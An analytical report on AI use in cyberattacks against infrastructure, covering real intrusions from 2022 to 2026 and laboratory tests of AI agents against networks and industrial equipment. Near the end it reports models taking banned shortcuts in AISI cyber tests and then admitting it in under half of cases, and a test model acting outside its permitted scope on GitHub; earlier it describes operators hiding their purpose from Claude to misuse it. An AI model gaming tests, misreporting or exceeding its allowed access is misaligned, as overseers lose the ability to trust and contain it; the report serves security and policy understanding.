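On 10 October 2022, as Russian missiles hit power facilities across Ukraine, hackers opened breakers at a Ukrainian substation and caused an outage. Two days later they wiped computers on the utility's office network. In November 2023, Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, identified the hackers as Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit that US prosecutors had blamed for the Industroyer and NotPetya attacks. People ran this operation through the utility's own control software instead of using malware built to run unattended.

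The case is the best-documented overlap between cyber and physical attacks on a power grid. Mandiant thought the hackers might have been ready up to three weeks earlier, so they may have been waiting for the strikes. But it said it lacked the evidence to establish a link, and two Russian organisations working to separate plans could have struck at the same time once by chance.

Mandiant did not disclose how many customers lost power or for how long, so nobody outside the investigation can say how much the hackers added to the missiles' effect. They probably added little lasting damage, because staff can close a breaker again once they regain control of it, whereas a destroyed transformer may take months to replace. A cyber attack could still help the attacker by switching off a substation at a chosen minute, or by confusing operators who are already dealing with missile damage.

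### How much of the 2025 espionage campaign was automated

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was aimed at information. Just Security, a law and policy site, lists technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies among the roughly 30 targets, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests contact with industrial equipment. The operators built a framework that let Claude run existing hacking tools, and they hid the purpose of the work from the model.

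Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work drew objections within days. Dan Tentler, a security researcher interviewed by Ars Technica, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont and other researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could use to check the account. Critics also pointed out that the tools were ordinary and that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

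The most serious of these complaints is that evidence is missing. Only Anthropic could see the conversations with Claude, and it has a commercial interest in its model seeming powerful, although it also had to admit that a hostile group had misused its product for espionage. The low number of successes is harder to interpret because hackers do not publish their failures, so there is no human success rate to compare it with.

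The percentage also depends on what one counts. In the sequence that Anthropic timed, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was about 1 to 14 per cent. If Anthropic had counted only the decisions about whom to attack and which data to take, the human share would have been close to 100 per cent. The classification is less sensitive than the percentage, because the intrusion would still count as AI-orchestrated if Claude had done only 60 per cent of the steps.

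Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, but it published too little for outsiders to test that judgement. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check them. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, said this made a fully autonomous attack unlikely for the time being. That expectation held for less than a year. Nobody was directing the AI in the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, or in the one that Google described in November.

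### A water company in Monterrey

Investigators had much more direct evidence about an intrusion in Mexico, because researchers at Gambit Security recovered some of the intruder's materials. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official and civilian data. The researchers asked Dragos to help with the materials concerning the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 items, most of them AI-written scripts.

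According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder used two commercial AI systems. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. One program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long, and another went from a basic version to a professional-quality tool within two days.

The intruder entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. The materials don't suggest that the intruder was looking for industrial equipment or knew much about it. Within hours, Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the operational technology. It recognised the server's purpose, rated it as a valuable target and looked for a way in. The automated login attempts failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder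 had breached the industrial side. No one has reported any effect on pumps or valves.

This case is near the boundary between AI-assisted and AI-orchestrated. The person worked through prompts and replies, which suggests assistance, and Dragos's detailed study calls the compromise "AI-assisted". But Dragos also describes Claude as the "primary technical executor", and the decision to target the industrial server began with the AI's own assessment. By the definitions used here, at least that part of the intrusion is closer to orchestration.

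The attacker remains unknown, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. Attackers who use commercial AI to write their tools leave fewer personal habits in the code for analysts to recognise. This may make attribution harder in general, although one unidentified intruder is weak evidence for that.

### Ten hours inside a company network

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a 2026 ransomware attack on a company. Several AI agents worked at the same time, each on a different layer of the company's defences, and shared their results. They mapped the network, collected passwords and gained administrative control. The attacker then used the company's own AI services to continue the operation, and also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's security failings.

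The whole intrusion took less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimated that human teams would have needed about two weeks for the same work. The intrusion was therefore at least 33 times faster in elapsed time, or about eight times faster if the two weeks are counted as eight-hour working days. Both figures are rough, because Unit 42 did not test a human team on the same network.

Unit 42 calls the attack "AI-assisted" in the title of its report, says in the opening lines that AI breached the network "autonomously", and labels its diagram "AI-orchestrated". The last description fits best, because the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, while the agents carried out the steps and changed course when something failed. One ordinary safeguard, the company's rules for changing important code, blocked an attempt to plant a backdoor.

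Part of the evidence came from the attacker, who told Unit 42 about the AI models during the ransom negotiations. An extortionist has reasons to exaggerate, since a frightened victim may pay sooner. But Unit 42 also found traces consistent with the story, including parallel requests to several AI models and files that passed information from one agent to another. Unit 42 named no person, group or country, and it mentioned no industrial equipment. A reader may want a second source, as Anthropic's critics did, and Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a service against this kind of attack. Still, Unit 42 investigated from the victim's side, Gambit and Dragos had the intruder's files, and Anthropic had its records of Claude. All of them found that AI did a large share of the technical work, which makes Anthropic's general claim easier to believe than it was in November 2025.

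### Attacks on industrial controllers in 2026

A different set of events caused the physical disruption. The two sets are easy to confuse because they happened in the same months and involved similar equipment.

| Event | Who links it to Iran | AI use reported | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of US controllers, from March | US agencies, as a formal assessment | no | interrupted operations and financial loss in some cases |
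| Attacks on US water systems, July and August | officials, as a suspicion | no | boil-water notices, manual operation |
| Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, August | nobody in the official warning | yes | preparation, no damage |
| Shutdown of a small UK generator, July | newspapers | no | four days offline |

On 7 April 2026, the FBI and six other US agencies reported in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting programmable logic controllers since at least March. The victims included local governments, water companies and energy companies. The agencies thought the group wanted to cause disruption inside the United States and had escalated its attacks because of the war with Iran. They had seen similar attacks from November 2023 onwards, in which a group working for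 Iran's Revolutionary Guards compromised at least 75 devices, many of them in the water sector.

An update on 22 July described more dangerous changes. The hackers had altered or deleted parts of the controllers' programs and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. At one site, the altered program overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies reported no injuries or explosions. A mechanical safeguard, such as the float switch on a water tank, would still work after such a change, but a plant that relied on the controller for its safety functions would have lost them.

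The hackers reached controllers that were connected directly to the internet, so they did not have to cross from an office network to an industrial one, the step that stopped the intruder in Monterrey. A fairly simple attack on an exposed controller can have a larger physical effect than a sophisticated attack on a plant that keeps the two networks well separated. This probably explains much of the difference between the AI cases and the Iranian ones.

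About a week after the update, malicious activity affected technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, CBS News reported in *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. State officials said the attack targeted operating technology (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Authorities were still searching for the source when the Associated Press published *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* on 30 July 2026.

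Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reported the next day that the attacks had reached several states. US officials said some utilities had told customers to boil their water and had switched to running their equipment manually. Utilities issue boil-water notices as a precaution when they cannot be sure the water is safe, so a notice does not show that anyone contaminated it. Manual operation kept the systems going without the affected technology but took more staff time.

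By early August the number of states reporting cyberattacks on water systems had risen to at least 12, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. A link to Iran was still only suspected on 20 August, when Jones (2026) reviewed the case in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*. The agencies' assessment of Iranian responsibility in the 22 July update does not settle the matter, because it predates the Minnesota attacks.

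The US National Security Agency announced on 19 August that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States (NSA, 2026). *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), the full advisory, covers sectors including energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing. The issuing agencies thought the hackers were probably studying particular sites and testing their tools to cause disruption later. They called it an active threat but reported no disruption so far. As far as one can tell, people chose the targets and ran the tools, with AI assisting them rather than acting alone.

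The August advisory names no country. Siemens equipment also appears in the July update about the Iranian-affiliated group, so Iran may have been using AI to attack American controllers. But the five agencies that issued the August advisory had all signed the earlier one, and they did not connect the two. They may have lacked evidence of a link or kept it secret. Siemens controllers are also common enough that unrelated groups could attack them.

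### The British generator

The reported shutdown in Britain is the longest single physical interruption among these cases, but there is little public evidence for it. On 22 August the *Telegraph* reported that hackers linked to Iran had forced a power plant offline for four days in July. According to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026), a government spokesperson confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" without naming Iran, and said the wider energy system had never been at risk.

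Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* also cites newspapers for the attribution to Iran. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* notes that almost everything known about the case comes from the *Telegraph*, even where other outlets ran their own stories. In the SecurityWeek article, Robert M. Lee, the head of Dragos, wrote that "it's probably Iran" but that "probably isn't enough in geopolitics." He warned that people who rush to blame Iran for this attack or the American water attacks could fall for another country's deception.

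The *Irish Times* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was understood to have received no outage reports from regulated operators of power stations, but Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* cites the *Telegraph* as saying the centre knew about the incident. Both could be right if the generator was too small for its owner to be a regulated operator.

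It is also unclear who stopped the generator. The hackers may have sent a command, or the owner may have shut it down as a precaution and spent four days making sure the controls were clean. The effect on output is the same either way, but the two explanations imply quite different levels of skill on the attackers' part.

A grid that follows the N-1 rule can absorb the loss of one small generator. Phil Tonkin of Dragos was more concerned that someone could repeat such an attack at many sites. The British grid operator NESO gives a similar warning, based on an attempt to disrupt Poland's energy system in December 2025. The attackers targeted distributed energy resources, which are small, scattered sites such as wind and solar farms. CERT Polska, the national response team, reported that about 30 wind and solar farms lost communication with the grid operator but continued to generate. A capable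 attacker can therefore reach many sites, but neither the British case nor the Polish one shows that an attacker could shut down enough sites at once to cause a blackout.

### Warnings from late 2026

In November and December, government agencies began to describe AI-run intrusions as something they dealt with regularly. An FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), described an openly published framework of AI agents meant for testing network security. Several groups had used it for real attacks since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers used it to steal the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The developer withdrew the framework in October, but copies remained in circulation.

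The FBI broadened the warning on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). A presidential order requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the term does not mean that the software was smarter than people. The FBI described a shift towards "largely automated" attacks, with AI handling several stages from reconnaissance to data theft. Since at least October, the attackers had struck organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement.

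In *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, Skinner (2026) reports that the FBI identified neither the victims nor the attackers, and that CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026), from the news digest Monitum OT, relays a report that people direct these tools. If so, most of the attacks are AI-orchestrated, although the framework's name and many headlines call them autonomous.

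Switzerland reported its first cases on 24 November. According to Swiss NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026), attackers using an AI agent had hit organisations in at least two sectors, including operators of critical infrastructure. In May, Swiss NCSC's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) had described the scale of autonomous AI attacks as unclear. By November, the agency expected more attacks that were both rapid and successful.

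The Swiss agency added that the attackers had compromised the victim's IT systems in every case it knew of. Failed attacks may be missing from these cases, because an organisation that repels an attack may never learn that an AI agent was behind it, or may see no reason to report it. The new cases are a small part of the agency's work, since operators of critical infrastructure filed 200 mandatory reports of cyber attacks in the first half of 2026.

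Italy's cybersecurity agency gave a similar warning about AI agents and critical infrastructure, as Industrial Cyber Brief (2026) reported in *Swiss and Italian agencies warn of AI-driven automated attacks*, a digest of a BleepingComputer article. The digest names no Italian victims, so it adds little evidence of attacks there.

In these warnings, "critical infrastructure" refers to the organisations attacked, not necessarily to their industrial equipment. The FBI described data theft and the Swiss agency described compromised IT systems, and neither reported that AI agents had affected industrial equipment. Two weeks before its notice about AI agents, the Swiss agency reported attacks on the control systems of cooling and refrigeration plants, but it did not mention AI in connection with them.

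### Whether AI adds new industrial capability

Dragos concluded from its investigations that current AI models speed up familiar attack methods and make industrial systems more visible to intruders who are already in the office network, but do not give attackers new capabilities against those systems. Dragos sells industrial security, so it would have had more to gain from a more alarming conclusion, although its advice to buy better monitoring also suits its business.

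The Monterrey and Unit 42 cases support that view. In both, the AI used known techniques, and ordinary access controls stopped it at important points. The physical disruption of 2026 also supports it, though less directly. People caused that disruption by reaching inadequately protected equipment, without any reported help from AI.

US agencies describe the change in stronger terms. In the August advisory, they wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attacks on industrial systems. In its September 2026 strategy, the FBI said that AI shortens intrusions and lowers barriers for less sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop reported that Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, spoke of attackers gaining "speed and capability".

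Much of this disagreement is about whether a capability has to be new to experts or only to the person using it. The scripts in the August advisory drew on public information and known flaws, so they gave the most skilled hackers nothing they lacked. But the scripts could give someone who had never worked with a controller an industrial attack tool they would not otherwise have. Dragos is right that AI has not produced a new kind of industrial attack in any public case. In its own account of Monterrey, however, the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and Claude supplied it, so Claude did more than save the intruder time.

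Speed can also change the outcome without any gain in skill. Suppose a criminal needs two weeks for each intrusion, and one in 50 leads to a control system. Working all year, the criminal would reach a control system about once every two years. If AI agents took ten hours per intrusion and ran without a break, the same success rate would mean reaching a control system about 18 times a year. The real number would be lower, because easy targets run out, defenders learn and someone still has to make decisions. Faster intrusions also give defenders less time to respond. A utility that usually discovers intruders after three days would catch the two-week intrusion while it was still under way, but would discover the ten-hour one more than two days after it ended.

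Causing a chosen physical effect is harder than reaching the controls, and speed may help less with it. Stuxnet's makers had to know how the centrifuges behaved, and the attackers behind Industroyer apparently failed to cause lasting damage despite months of access. In the published cases, no AI agent has got far enough to face that problem. Dragos also based its judgement on intrusions up to early 2026, when attackers had weaker models than they have now. A single confirmed case of an agent working out how a plant's process behaved and using that knowledge to damage the plant would overturn Dragos's judgement.

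## Laboratory tests of AI agents against networks and industrial equipment

AI agents can now take over a well-defended office network in a laboratory without human help, and in at least one laboratory they have made industrial equipment move. The best evidence on office networks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's tests were easier than a real intrusion in one important respect, because no security staff were trying to stop the AI. There is less evidence on industrial equipment, and much of it comes from companies that sell security services.

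### How a cyber range test works

The Last Ones, a cyber range that AISI built, simulates an attack on a company's office network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 computers in four sections, with weaknesses deliberately arranged into a chain of 32 steps. The AI agent starts with access to the network, so the test does not measure how an outsider would gain that access. The agent then works alone until it finishes or reaches its limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole chain.

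A run is a full success only if the agent completes every step. AISI also averages the number of steps completed per run, typically over ten runs, to measure partial progress. It is hard to estimate how much harm a partial run would cause in a real attack, because an intruder who stalls at step 22 might have gained nothing or might already have the files they wanted.

Scores also depend on how much computing power a model can use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each doubling of computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails with little computing power may therefore succeed for someone willing to pay for more.

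### Why a chain is harder than its steps

An agent that succeeds at each step of an attack with probability 0.9 would look very capable in a test of any single step, but it would complete a 20-step attack only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). If it can retry each failed step once, its chance of passing a step rises to 0.99 and its chance of completing the attack to 82 per cent.

| Chance of success per try | Full chain, one try per step | Full chain, two tries per step |
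|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

Repeating the whole attack also raises the chance of success. If each run has a 12 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 73 per cent. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but an agent that doesn't understand a step may fail at it however often it retries.

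On a real network, a failed attempt may also set off an alarm, which The Last Ones does not penalise. With unlimited retries and no alarms, the agent with a 90 per cent success rate always finishes eventually. If half of its failures alert a defender who shuts it out, it finishes only 34 per cent of the time.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed better on single tasks than on chains of tasks. AISI reported that it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level single tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On The Last Ones, a chain of 32 steps, it completed an average of 22 steps but finished only three of ten runs, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. If all the steps were equally hard, that completion rate would correspond to passing each one about 96 per cent of the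 time. At 98 per cent, the model would finish about half of all runs, so a modest gain in reliability per step can look like a sudden leap.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, the office range, in two of ten runs, and that no model had finished Cooling Tower at the time. Soon afterwards, Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview had previously finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, but ten runs are too few to tell whether the increase was a real improvement or luck.

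AISI then built a much harder range, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy simulates the office and research computers of a fictional company, not a power station as the name might suggest. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Two OpenAI models achieved this in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

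| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower (industrial) | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | none | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first tests | 3 of 10 | none | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later tests | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model never fails, because a model that succeeds nine times in ten would also succeed in all twelve more than a quarter of the time.

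The newer model was also cheaper. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines focused on the best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to hold for much longer. A fair comparison would need a human team attacking the same network, but some coverage instead compared the five hours taken to pass the test with the five months taken to design it.

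AISI reported that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the company's highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify for that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

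The agent began without login credentials, but a mistake in the network's configuration gave it access to internal systems that AISI had intended it to gain for itself. AISI treats the result as if an intruder already had a foothold. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that these models can spread through a hardened network than that they can get into one. AISI plans to test entry from outside and movement within the network separately in the next version.

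GPT-6 Astra, which won every completed run on Zero Energy, did less well in tests by Irregular, an outside laboratory that tests AI models' hacking ability. Its average success rate in Irregular's end-to-end attack scenarios was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In challenges involving real software and hardware, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top tier. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are imperfect.

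The ranges have changed too much to support a precise growth rate. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security reports that the institute later found its cyber estimates consistent with work by the nonprofit research group METR, which put the doubling time for software engineering at about 4.2 months. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026.

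### Agents that moved real equipment

The consulting firm Booz Allen ran the most direct public test on industrial equipment. Townsend (2026) reported on 14 October in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. In one case, they went from a compromised system at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They found their way around unfamiliar systems, changed course when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes.

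Booz Allen's agents went further than any AI agent has in a publicly known malicious attack. They crossed into the industrial network and acted there, while the AI's attempts to cross in the Monterrey intrusion failed. However, the 16 minutes do not include breaking into the edge of the network, and a laboratory has no undocumented, decades-old equipment. Moving a valve is also easier than damaging a plant. If an agent started the pump on the water tank described earlier, the float switch would still stop the pump before the tank overflowed.

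AI agents succeeded three times in ten on Cooling Tower and, half a year later, in all eight of Booz Allen's scenarios. Newer models probably account for some of the difference, but Booz Allen designed its own scenarios, which may have been easier or given the models better tools.

*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a smaller result from September, about AI assistance rather than autonomy. In the tests, Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs of the kind that water utilities use. This resembles the AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers that US agencies had reported in August.

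### Plans for attacks on industrial systems

The security company Frenos tested planning alone. Its researchers gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a particular objective. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported success rates that ranged from about 5 to about 90 per cent:

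| Models | Successful complete plans |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | roughly 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The second row is surprising because one would expect frontier models to lead. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the low scorers lacked the ability, refused to help or worked poorly with the software that guided them. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said that the setup was relatively simple and that a better one could have improved the results.

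A correct plan is only the first part of an attack. If a model plans correctly nine times in ten, and each of the plan's 20 steps works 95 per cent of the time with one try, the whole attack succeeds about 32 per cent of the time. The figure for a real plant could be far lower, because Frenos supplied information that an intruder would first have to collect, and some of it may be known only to the plant's engineers.

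Sabin points out that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack on a plant may interrupt service. An attacker who only wants disruption may therefore not need a very good plan.

### What the missing defenders would change

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but nobody monitored or responded to alarms. AISI had also switched off one group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Thesis9 notes that the small size gives an intruder less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

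Booz Allen reports that a security team took 45 minutes to get from a first alert to approval for a response, by which time an automated test attack had been in full control for 39 minutes. This suggests that human defenders may be too slow to stop such attacks, but the company did the research for a product that simulates AI attackers. On Zero Energy, by contrast, the faster model's median run lasted more than 15 hours, so a team that needed 45 minutes would have had most of a day to intervene if something had alerted it. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore networks without necessarily triggering alerts, so detection may matter more than the speed of approval.

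Other limits make the tests understate what AI can do. AISI described its result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human. A state with experienced hackers would presumably have them work with the AI, and no public range result covers skilled hackers and AI working together.

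The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of AISI cyber tests took banned shortcuts. When AISI questioned the models later, they acknowledged wrongdoing in fewer than half of cases. A shortcut may inflate a score by exploiting something that exists only in the test. But some shortcuts are evidence of useful skill, because a real intruder would not be bound by the test's rules.

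Booz Allen and Frenos both profit from demand for protection, and ExecutiveBiz reports that Booz Allen launched a product for misdirecting attackers' AI alongside one of its threat reports. Relying on either company's exact percentages would be a mistake. But AISI, which has no product to sell, also found agents completing long attacks. The commercial results on industrial equipment most need a second source, because AISI has published least on that subject.

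### When test models reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real outside systems during tests by companies or institutes. One OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in most cases the models used basic means, such as exposed credentials.

A model under test at AISI also acted outside its permitted scope, and the institute had to work with GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to remove what the model had left behind and notify the people affected. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI stressed that it had tested a configuration the public could not buy. AISI has since tightened internet access and added monitoring that can flag or stop such actions as they happen. It is also reviewing the design of its tests so that containment does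 not depend on the model complying with its limits.

These accidents partly answer the objection that ranges are unrealistic, because the models got into real systems that their owners had not set up for a test. But the models mostly got in by exploiting ordinary carelessness, so the incidents are weak evidence about hardened targets and no evidence about pumps or breakers. They are better evidence about the testers, four of whom were among the world's most capable AI developers and still misjudged how well they had isolated their experiments.

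### Why so little machinery has broken

AI agents can move equipment in a laboratory, but there are no public reports of them disrupting a working plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that attackers usually lack knowledge of the industrial process. Most intruders understand computers, but few know which valve matters, when it matters and what else will happen if it moves.

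The same article warns that AI is making this knowledge less scarce. In Monterrey the attempt to get in was worthless, but the AI's recognition of an industrial gateway mattered because some would-be attackers have been unable to manage that step alone. The Booz Allen and Frenos tests also suggest that AI is making such knowledge easier to obtain. Nobody has publicly tested whether an agent could use it to cause lasting damage at a plant with working safety equipment and operators who can intervene.

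Another, simpler explanation is that attackers have had little time with the models that did best in these tests, which came out in the autumn of 2026. They also may not have had the same version, since the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users face. Some attackers may also be holding back, because a government that has prepared a way into a rival's grid gains little by revealing it in peacetime.

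In the headline of its announcement *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The forecast has already come true if it includes attacks on an infrastructure operator's office computers, which Switzerland reported later the same month, but it is still open if an attack has to stop a turbine or a pump.

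### How far behind the downloadable models are

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters, or weights, of their best models private, so they can monitor users and cut them off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed closed models on cyber tasks by six to seven months.

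AISI earlier measured a gap of four to seven months for two older Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so their figures don't show that the gap has started to widen again. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, which is consistent with a gap of several months in a fast-moving field.

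The gap between Chinese and American models varies by skill, which an average in months does not show. According to Z.ai figures reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting software flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent against 83.8. It was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, completing 130 such tasks in a timed test while Mythos 5 completed 247. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* gave the best Chinese model 70 points for carrying out attacks, up from 47, against 86 for the best American one.

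Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw it, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That gives defenders little extra time compared with the existing lag. Price is not much of an obstacle either. AISI calculated that a full-budget run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

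Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that this progress had overtaken the debate about limiting access to the most capable models, which seems too strong. If the lag holds at six to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, would arrive around May or June 2027. Limits on access would have given defenders that time, which is enough to fix a good deal of software. AISI cautions, however, that the past gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

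### AI that finds and repairs flaws

An agent that can break into a network can also help defenders find the network's weaknesses before attackers do. AISI tried this on a test copy of its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several frontier models to look for insecure settings, and they found and fixed several real problems. The exercise was small, and the platform was a modern system that AISI could change at will.

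AI is also helping to find flaws on a far larger scale. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws across 269 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploit flaws.

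Those figures are encouraging, but they cover only flaws that have been found or fixed. A thousand fixes would make a program much safer if it had 1,200 serious flaws, but only slightly safer if it had 50,000. Nobody knows the total, and it grows whenever programmers add new code.

A published fix can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so its developer could not have stopped someone from doing the same with a downloaded copy.

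Industrial sites have the most to lose from this race because they often have to wait for a planned shutdown before updating. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a fix on 1 March, and attackers need three days to work out the flaw from it. An office that updates within a week is exposed for at most four days, while a water plant that waits for its shutdown on 1 June is exposed for 89. Using AI to help the manufacturer find the flaw sooner would not shorten the plant's exposure if the plant kept its schedule.

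Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, has argued that AI will help attackers more than defenders because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker can let an agent experiment on somebody else's network without caring whether it breaks something, while a utility that let an agent change its control systems would have to answer for any interruption. The argument is persuasive for plants that run all day, but less so for software companies, which can test an AI-written fix on a copy before releasing it.

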